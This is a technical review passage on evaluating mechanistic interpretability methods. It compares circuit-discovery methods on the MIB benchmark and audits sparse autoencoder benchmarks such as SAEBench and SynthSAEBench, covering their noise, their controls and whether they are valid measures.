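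| Task and model | Random | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | NAP-IG | IFR | UGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| IOI: Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| IOI: Gemma-2 | 0.69 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.75 | – |
| IOI: Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.83 | – |
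| Arithmetic: Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |
| Multiple choice: Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Multiple choice: Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.62 | – |
| Multiple choice: Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.48 | – |
| ARC Easy: Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.66 | – |
| ARC Easy: Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
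| ARC Challenge: Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.76 | – |

Methods that select edges do much better than NAP-IG, because keeping a neuron counts as keeping every edge that leaves its node. IFR averages 0.61, close to the random average of 0.72, and does worse than random on IOI in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

*MIB* concludes that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average on both metrics. The evidence is weak for CMD, where EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.068 and plain EAP averages 0.075. EAP would be slightly ahead if IOI on Qwen-2.5 were excluded. The CPR results support the conclusion much more strongly, with averages of 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.93 for EAP.

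*MIB* also publishes scores on the private test set, which show how much a method's CMD can vary. EAP's score on ARC Easy with Llama-3.1 goes from 0.11 on the public test set to 0.20 on the private one, although each has 1,188 questions. On the multiple-choice task with Qwen-2.5, it goes from 0.07 to 0.12. Most gaps between the leading methods are smaller than these changes. However, EAP-IG-activations' poor score on ARC with Llama-3.1 is almost the same on both test sets.

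### Matching the ablation used in the test

The EAP scores in the table use counterfactual values both to score the edges and to test the circuit. *MIB* also scored edges by the effect of replacing their values with their average over the dataset. On IOI with GPT-2, this raised the CMD from 0.03 to 0.29. "Optimal" ablation, which learns a constant replacement that does as little damage as possible, gave 0.30.

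The car dealership example suggests why. An average over many prompts erases which names appear in the sentence, so the edges that carry "Nick" and "John" from the first clause look important. In the test, these edges keep nearly the right values even outside the circuit, because the counterfactual has the same names there. Circuits found with averages therefore use part of their limited size on edges the test doesn't need. Counterfactual values do better partly because the test uses them too, so their advantage doesn't show that they find the model's mechanism more accurately in general.

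### Why exact patching does not always win

EAP and its IG variants can outperform exact patching, though they only approximate it. For IOI, exact patching has the lowest CMD on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 it scores 0.49, far worse than the approximations.

*MIB* suggests two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so it ran on fewer examples, which makes the scores noisier. Exact patching also changes one edge at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact, whereas the test replaces most edges at once. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attention head splits its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Suppressing either token shifts the attention to the other and leaves the output unchanged, so each looks unimportant by itself, but suppressing both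 changes the output.

In a well-known case from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, certain attention heads in GPT-2 copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if the first group fails. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured an effect of only 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they held later components at their normal values to prevent compensation, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

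However, IOI on GPT-2 is also where exact patching does best in MIB, so backups alone can't explain its failures elsewhere. UGS considers many edges at once, but it isn't the best method overall either. The shortage of examples seems a more likely reason for the score of 0.49, but *MIB* doesn't test this.

### InterpBench, where the circuit is known

A circuit with a low CMD reproduces the model's preference but may not contain the edges the model uses. To check the edges directly, *MIB* uses its InterpBench model, a small transformer with six layers of four heads each. The model was trained to perform IOI using a simplified version of the circuit researchers described in GPT-2.

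The score is the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in sparse probing. It measures how well a method separates the true circuit's edges from all other edges, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | InterpBench AUROC | CMD for IOI on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
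| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The two rankings have a rank correlation close to zero when the random circuits are left out, and it rises only to about 0.35 without exact patching. EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner in *MIB*, ties with IFR. Average values beat counterfactual ones, the reverse of the CMD result. This reversal fits the explanation that counterfactual values benefit from matching the test.

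Exact patching comes last, well below chance, so it tends to rank the true circuit's edges below the others. This may be because edges with strong negative effects belong to the circuit but end up at the bottom of a signed ranking.

AUROC and CMD are likely to disagree somewhat because AUROC counts every edge of the true circuit equally, while CMD can be low even if a circuit contains only the strongest edges. InterpBench is also a single small model whose circuit comes from special training, and ordinary language models may be organised differently. Still, its results give little support to the ranking by CMD.

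### Gains at BlackboxNLP 2025

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP shared task. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the edge scores of EAP, its two IG variants and edge pruning, which learns a mask. This ensemble raised the average CPR on the private test set from 1.59 to 1.83 across three combinations of model and task.

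The ensemble's average CMD was 0.03, the same as the baseline's. Mondorf and colleagues label the baseline EAP-IG-inputs, but its scores match *MIB*'s private scores for EAP-IG-activations. *MIB*'s scores for EAP-IG-inputs average 0.043, and the ensemble's improvement over them comes entirely from the multiple-choice task, which has 50 private test questions.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, studied how to turn edge scores into circuits. They recomputed the EAP-IG scores on ten resamples of the training data and found that 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. They dropped edges whose sign was uncertain, as a form of regularisation. They also reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and used integer programming to find the connected set of edges with the highest total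 score.

The CPR improved in four of six comparisons, most clearly on IOI with Qwen-2.5, from 2.27 to 2.51. The CMD also improved in four of six, but by 0.003 at most, and in one of the other two it got worse by 0.010. Integer programming found edges with much higher total scores than the usual greedy search, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores may be the weak point. This fits the problem with exact patching, since adding up separate effects can't account for edges that can substitute for each other.

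In their overview, Arad and colleagues find no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. Their table of CMD scores is captioned as covering the private test set, but its baseline scores are the ones *MIB* published for the public set. Small differences between the entries and the baselines could therefore come from the test data.

### Overshooting the model

Several later methods try to account for interactions between components. Edin and colleagues changed how gradients pass through attention and normalisation layers. Their method had an average CPR of 2.13 on the public test set, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, and about the same CMD. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction to EAP that accounts for how the gradient changes. The corrected method beat EAP and EAP-IG on both metrics in five of six combinations of model and task.

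By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka Attribution, led MIB's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Because every size is equally likely, it comes close to optimising CPR directly.

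A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favor the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote an answer, but they don't describe the model's behavior well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits through MIB's evaluator and found an average CMD of about 0.92, worse than the 0.72 of *MIB*'s random circuits. Their own method, JuntaLearner, averaged 0.24. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Matryoshka Attribution, which was trained to produce a large logit difference rather than to match the model, but it shows that a method can lead on one of MIB's metrics and do very badly on the other.

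Both papers propose summaries that give more weight to small circuits. Arora and colleagues measure how often a circuit prefers the right answer and average this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a circuit recognition score, which averages faithfulness on a logarithmic scale and counts any value above 1 as 1. On such a scale, circuits between 0.1% and 1% of the model get a third of the weight, compared with about 1% on a linear scale. The cap stops rewarding faithfulness above 1 but doesn't penalize it, and Matryoshka Attribution still beats JuntaLearner on this version of faithfulness.

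Another objection is that faithfulness shows only that a circuit can produce the behaviour, not that the model needs it or that its components serve only that task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also remove the circuit and subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the attention heads that EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted four of five target tasks about as much as removing those chosen by the best methods. But on three tasks the score was negative, because the removal damaged other tasks more, on average, than the target. The top heads often recurred across tasks, so they were probably general-purpose.

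Averaging over prompts can also hide errors. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 3 on each of two prompts. A circuit prefers the right answer by 7 on one prompt and the wrong answer by 1 on the other. Its average is also 3, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead compares the circuit's choice with the model's on each prompt, including prompts that the model gets wrong. By this measure, the circuit agrees with the model on only one of the two prompts.

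## Which tasks separate better methods from worse

A benchmark helps people choose between methods only if better methods score higher, and by more than the score varies by chance. Karvonen and colleagues found large differences between SAE designs on several SAEBench tasks. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six of its tests, concluding that SCR and TPP are unfit for comparing SAEs and that the other four are worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

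### Differences between designs in SAEBench

Among SAEs with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead is clearest at L0 values between 40 and 200 and often disappears above 200.

At an L0 below 100, reconstruction gives a different ranking, with Matryoshka SAEs fifth of seven. BatchTopK SAEs, which share a budget of active latents across a batch of tokens, did best on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and basic ReLU SAEs.

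Results were more consistent for the oldest design, the basic ReLU SAE. Every other design beat it on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The exception was sparse probing with one latent, where ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest. However, sparse probing scores varied little across designs, widths or levels of sparsity.

Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, and they regard these differences as clear despite noise in some metrics. They seem to have trained only one SAE for each combination of design, width and target L0, so any single result could be luck, but a lead at most of the six L0 values they tested is unlikely to be. The SCR lead didn't appear on Pythia-160M, so it may depend on the language model.

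Most designs also got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew, even though their loss-recovered scores generally improved. On SCR, only Matryoshka and basic ReLU SAEs improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the ReLU SAEs started with the lowest scores. Gemma Scope SAEs, which go up to a million latents, also did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP at larger widths.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka SAEs avoid this because their smallest nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. It has too few latents to give every specific concept its own, so general latents remain.

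### Noise from running the same test again

Chanin first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The description test, for example, uses the seed to choose which latents to sample. Because the SAE stayed the same, any change in its score was noise.

Suppose two SAEs get one run each, and the scores of a single SAE have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is itself an estimate from five runs, Chanin uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is:

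$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

If each SAE gets $S$ runs, the formula becomes:

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. (Chanin's text gives rounded multipliers of 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula and would accept some noise as a real difference.)

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference, one run each | Five runs each |
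|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Description scoring | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
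| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.031 |

TPP at $N=10$ has the worst result. Its smallest reliable difference is larger than the SAE's score, so a single run can't distinguish the SAE from one that scores zero.

SCR scores are much less noisy relative to their size. At $N=20$, the value Karvonen and colleagues use, the mean is 0.263 and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.03. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead of 30–40% would be roughly 0.08 to 0.10, so test noise alone can't explain it.

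RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of two scores, cause and isolation, and varies much less than either. Its standard deviation is 0.001, but would be about 0.013 if the noise in the two scores were independent. The two must therefore move in opposite directions, presumably because a mask that transfers more of Tokyo's latents to Paris changes the country in more cases but also disturbs more of the other facts.

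These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. In the audit's tables, the noise varies more between SAEs than the roughly twofold limit Chanin states. For SCR at $N=500$, the standard deviation is 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 Small.

A low-noise test can also fail to separate SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents both score 0.763 on sae-probes with one latent. SCR is noisier, but their SCR scores at $N=10$ differ by 0.113, more than three times the smallest reliable difference. The gap in SCR scores alone doesn't show which SAE is better.

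### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 checkpoints of every SAE. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, description scores and RAVEL disentanglement improved during training. TPP rose at $N=10$ but fell for all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more.

SCR fell for all four SAEs at $N=50$ and above, and for both BatchTopK SAEs at $N=10$. The steeper of the two declines at $N=10$ was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens that Chanin analysed. This total drop is about three times the smallest reliable difference.

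Chanin concludes that the scores wrongly imply that training makes an SAE worse. This suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on an SAE getting better at separating concepts throughout training. The sparsity objective rewards absorption, so longer training could improve reconstruction and also produce more absorption. A falling SCR score might then be correct. The slopes also leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they don't show that an untrained SAE beats a trained one.

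Later evidence makes this alternative more plausible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four SAE designs on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million activations. SAEs trained on less data often did better on absorption, while SCR and RAVEL scores showed no consistent trend.

In one comparison of basic ReLU SAEs, RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.657 with 5 million activations to 0.641 with 500 million. So a score can fall with more data even on a metric that Chanin recommends, although these SAEs had an L0 of about 1,300, far above the usual range.

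TPP hardly changed with the amount of data, which Ghosh and colleagues take as a sign that separating classes needs little training. Given the audit's noise figures, it seems at least as likely that TPP is too insensitive to show a difference. Ghosh and colleagues also tested unlearning, which Chanin did not, and found it the most sensitive to the SAE's settings. For one ReLU configuration, the unlearning score was 0.006, 0.024, 0.011 and 0.008 as the data increased from 5 million to 500 million activations. Without repeated runs, these changes could easily be noise.

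The checkpoints also show how well each metric separates the four SAEs in Chanin's experiment. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical jitter between checkpoints of one SAE, after removing the overall trend:

| Metric | Spread between SAEs ÷ jitter |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 |
| SCR, $N$ from 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 |
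| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Description scoring | 1.8 |
| TPP, $N=5$, 10 or 500 | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 |

At small $N$, SCR separates these SAEs almost as well as one-latent sparse probing does, so the main doubt about SCR is whether the SAEs it ranks higher are actually better.

### Small differences between Matryoshka SAEs

BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs are very different designs, but researchers more often compare small changes to a single design. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner dictionary sizes each training step used, from one to four. Training each variant with three different seeds made it possible to measure random variation in training as well as in testing.

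For each metric, Chanin split the variance of the scores into three parts: differences between variants, between training seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. The share due to the variant is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, it exceeded 0.20 for only seven of the 34 metrics. Four of these describe training rather than a downstream task: the fraction of latents that ever fire and three measures of reconstruction. The other three were sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five latents (0.25) and RAVEL disentanglement (0.25).

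For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. A researcher who trained each variant once would therefore mostly be measuring differences between seeds. For SCR at $N=10$, the variant accounted for 9% of the variance.

Chanin also notes that nine metrics ranked a different variant best for each of the three seeds. This is not separate evidence against these metrics, because if the best of the four variants were random for each seed, all three winners would differ 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 metrics.

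Another weakness of the experiment as a test of the benchmark is that the four variants may be almost equally good at separating concepts, in which case a sound metric should give them nearly equal scores. The variants do differ, since the reconstruction measures rank them in the same order for every seed, but better reconstruction need not mean better latents, which is why SAEBench exists. Still, the result shows that SAEBench gives little help in choosing between variants with differences of this size.

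The metrics also ranked the Matryoshka variants less consistently than the four SAEs of different designs, with an average rank correlation between metrics of 0.08 compared with 0.44. Sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents ranked the variants in somewhat opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

### SynthSAEBench, where the features are known

A metric could be stable and separate SAEs consistently but still measure the wrong thing. Checking for this requires SAEs whose quality is known, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces the language model with a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 feature directions.

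For each activation, the program first decides which features fire. Some features are common and others rare, and some tend to fire together. About two thirds of them belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of each parent fires. "Dog", for example, would need "animal" and exclude "bird". The program then draws a strength $c_i$ for each active feature and adds up the directions $d_i$, along with a constant vector $b$:

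$$x = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

On average, 34 features fire at once. The vectors have only 768 entries, so the directions overlap slightly, as they do in a language model according to the superposition hypothesis. The SAE is given only $x$. It has 4,096 latents, fewer than there are features, because researchers expect the same of SAEs for language models.

Two scores compare the trained SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the directions match as closely as possible overall, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs:

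$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. The other score, F1, checks whether each latent fires when its best-matching feature does.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, as SAEBench also found on Gemma-2-2B. Their best F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed better, but their MCC and F1 fell.

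Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the overall pattern held when they changed the depth of the hierarchy, the correlations and the firing rates. These checks matter because the trees could favour Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries suit general and specific concepts. The pattern held less well when the strength of each feature varied a lot, and basic SAEs then had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that real models may represent some concepts in ways other than single directions, and that nobody knows the right settings for imitating a language model.

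### Testing the tasks against known features

Chanin built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for these artificial activations. A sparse probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether either of two features is. RAVEL and description scoring need real language, so this test can't cover them.

The audit used 35 trained SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of L0. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that it learns roughly the 4,096 most common features and treated the rarer ones as a negative control. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking of the SAEs and their ranking by MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement.

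| Test | Latents used | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, single rare features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.01, 0.23, 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 10, 100, 500 | 0.42, 0.75, 0.71 |
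| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Sparse probing is the best task for separating better SAEs from worse ones. Its scores track MCC for features the SAE should have learned and are largely unaffected by other features. However, the scores saturate when probes use 16 latents. Almost every trained SAE then had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEBench's main results use one latent, which leaves more room for scores to differ.

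At $N=10$, TPP is unrelated to MCC and has a correlation of −0.69 with F1. At $N=100$ and $N=500$, TPP tracks MCC but falls during training, so none of the three values of $N$ in the table passes both tests. TPP also tracks MCC better on the rare features than on the common ones, so it probably responds to how the SAE mixes features.

SCR at $N=10$ tracks MCC nearly as well as one-latent sparse probing. Yet a perfect SAE, whose latents were exact copies of the 4,096 common features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR, possibly because SCR removes a fixed number of latents. The perfect SAE stores a single spurious feature in one latent, so the other nine removed latents represent other features, some of which may help with the target concept. This would also fit SCR's negative correlation with MCC at large $N$.

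Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the synthetic model and found that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each version had only five trained SAEs, which weakens this evidence, because the correlation between two random rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

TPP did better on the altered versions. At $N=10$, its correlations for common features were between 0.65 and 0.77, compared with 0.18 on the standard version. These figures include the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones, which makes a positive correlation easier to get. Even so, the results suggest that TPP's failure depends partly on the synthetic design.

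Results from other synthetic studies also depend on their assumptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 true features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50.

### How far the audit undermines SAEBench's rankings

Matryoshka SAEs lead on five SAEBench metrics: SCR, TPP, sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues themselves saw little separation between designs on sparse probing. RAVEL did well in both of the tests in Chanin's audit that could include it, but the audit did not cover absorption. The claimed margins of 30–40% are on SCR and absorption, so the audit casts doubt only on the SCR margin.

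There is still good evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better, because they also recovered the largest number of true features in SynthSAEBench. The evidence that wider dictionaries separate concepts worse is weaker. It comes mainly from SCR and TPP, which both remove a fixed number of latents, and from absorption, which SAEBench measures only on first letters.

The audit's argument is strong for smaller changes to a design. The most defensible way to compare such variants is to use sae-probes and RAVEL disentanglement and to train each variant several times, since repeating only the evaluation misses the random variation between training runs. Differences between kinds of method can be much larger, such as the 28-point gap between DAS and SAE features on MIB's answer-position task.

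The audit's training experiments use only Gemma-2-2B, and the four SAEs of different designs were each trained only once. The audit used three seeds to split the variance among the Matryoshka variants, which is the minimum, so the individual shares are imprecise. The main correlations with true features come from one synthetic design. The noise measurements are broader, covering four SAEs from three language model families.

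### Metrics after the audit

Researchers have continued to use SCR and TPP. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) reports both at seven values of $N$, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) uses six. Reporting several values shows whether a conclusion depends on $N$, but the score may still track the wrong property at many of them.

A newer metric, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), is meant to make description scoring more discriminating. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that a judge who predicts only whether a latent fires can't detect errors about how strongly it fires. DAME gives the judge a description and three passages on which the latent has low, medium and high values. The judge has to rank the passages by value, and a random guess is right one time in six.

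One test compared the true descriptions of 80 synthetic features with false ones that swapped the passages with high and medium values. DAME ranked the true description higher for all 80 features. Scoring based on whether a feature fires ranked it higher for at most 22.

DAME also samples latents according to their dominance, which is their average share of the SAE's total activation. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered 61.8% of the triples correctly for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. An average over all latents therefore slightly overstates how well people can understand the ones that contribute most to a reconstruction.

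Averaged over DAME's four dominance groups, Matryoshka SAEs score about 65%, below P-anneal SAEs at 69% and BatchTopK SAEs at 66%. This is consistent with SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs had five leads but did not lead on description scoring either. The averages are a poor way to rank designs because the SAEs differ in L0, and Zhang and Wang suspect that high L0 values affected the results for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

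## How a high score can arise without a better interpretation

Repeating a test reduces random error, but a score can still be high every time for the wrong reason. A good way to check for this is to run the test on a control, a deliberately damaged or random version of the method, and see how far the score falls.

### Tests that ignore the decoder

Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. Each latent still fired on the same tokens but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. A second control had random weights and a firing threshold that kept its L0 at 124.5, compared with the intact SAE's 124.7.

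| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Description scoring | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

(Chanin used less data than usual for some of these tests, so the intact SAE's scores differ from those elsewhere in the audit.)

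The first three tests use only the encoder's output, so they can't detect the damage. SCR detects it because setting a latent to zero now subtracts an unrelated direction from the activation, which leaves the biased probe as biased as before. Chanin counts TPP as detecting it too, but the drop of 0.042 is only about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the intact SAE's score. With three runs per SAE, the drop could be due to chance.

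The RAVEL score drops sharply, but the drop may have little to do with separating concepts. Both controls score far below 0.5, the score for doing nothing. Because SAEBench omits the error term in this test, a shuffled decoder probably disrupts the model's answers to every prompt. Any SAE with very poor reconstruction might score as badly.

SCR is one of the noisier tests in the suite, but it detects a fault that the steadiest tests miss. Chanin advises researchers to drop SCR and TPP, and of the downstream tests the audit recommends, only RAVEL uses the decoder.

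A shuffled decoder would be obvious from the SAE's enormous reconstruction error, but smaller decoder faults are common. In feature absorption, for example, the decoder direction of a "snake" latent also carries "starts with S". A probe for "snake" can still be perfect, because the latent fires on exactly the right word.

The random SAE also sets a high baseline, with a probing accuracy of 0.744 that could pass for a weak but meaningful result. If scores were rescaled so that 0.744 became 0 and perfect accuracy stayed at 1, the intact SAE would score 0.45. Random latents do this well partly because the test picks the best five of 16,000, and some will differ between two classes of text by chance.

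A probe can even do well on a concept for which the SAE has no latent. According to Chanin, this happens because latents for correlated features stand in for the missing one. In Chanin's standard synthetic model, probing scores for features too rare for the SAE to learn had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the SAE's true quality. The correlation rose to 0.73 when all features fired 1.5 times as often, but that figure comes from only nine SAEs, some of them controls.

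### Scoring descriptions without reading them

Description scoring has a similar weakness if the test passages reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. The paper used data from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their descriptions.

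Neuronpedia cut each passage to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of the passages where the latent fires, its peak is on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on firing and non-firing passages), while the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838.

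Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, and the 0.979 depends on a guess about the code's version. A rule that uses only the number of marks doesn't depend on that guess and scored 0.969. This is strong evidence that fuzzing data can reveal the answers, but not that the language models used the cue. In the few cases where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it.

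SAEBench's version doesn't mark the test passages, so it has no such cue. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description and the score with shuffled descriptions. In one test on 49 latents, a model's predicted activation values correlated with the true values at 0.331 given the right descriptions and at 0.013 given shuffled ones.

A description can also be true but too broad to identify a latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls it a collision when several latents share one description, and reports a collision rate of 82.1% in descriptions that experts wrote for Marks and colleagues. The usual test doesn't penalise overly broad descriptions, because most of its non-firing passages are random. If ten latents respond to different kinds of legal text, "legal language" might score well for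 all ten. The test would be harder to pass if the non-firing passages for each latent were ones that activate the other nine.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE has to be trained for it to score well. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
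- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the encoder learns as usual, and each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They included the soft-frozen version because they noticed that reconstruction stopped improving much after about 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to their initial values.

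The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, trained on 500 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues report that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones on description scoring (0.87 compared with 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 and 0.72). These are the detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, where explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs:

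| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
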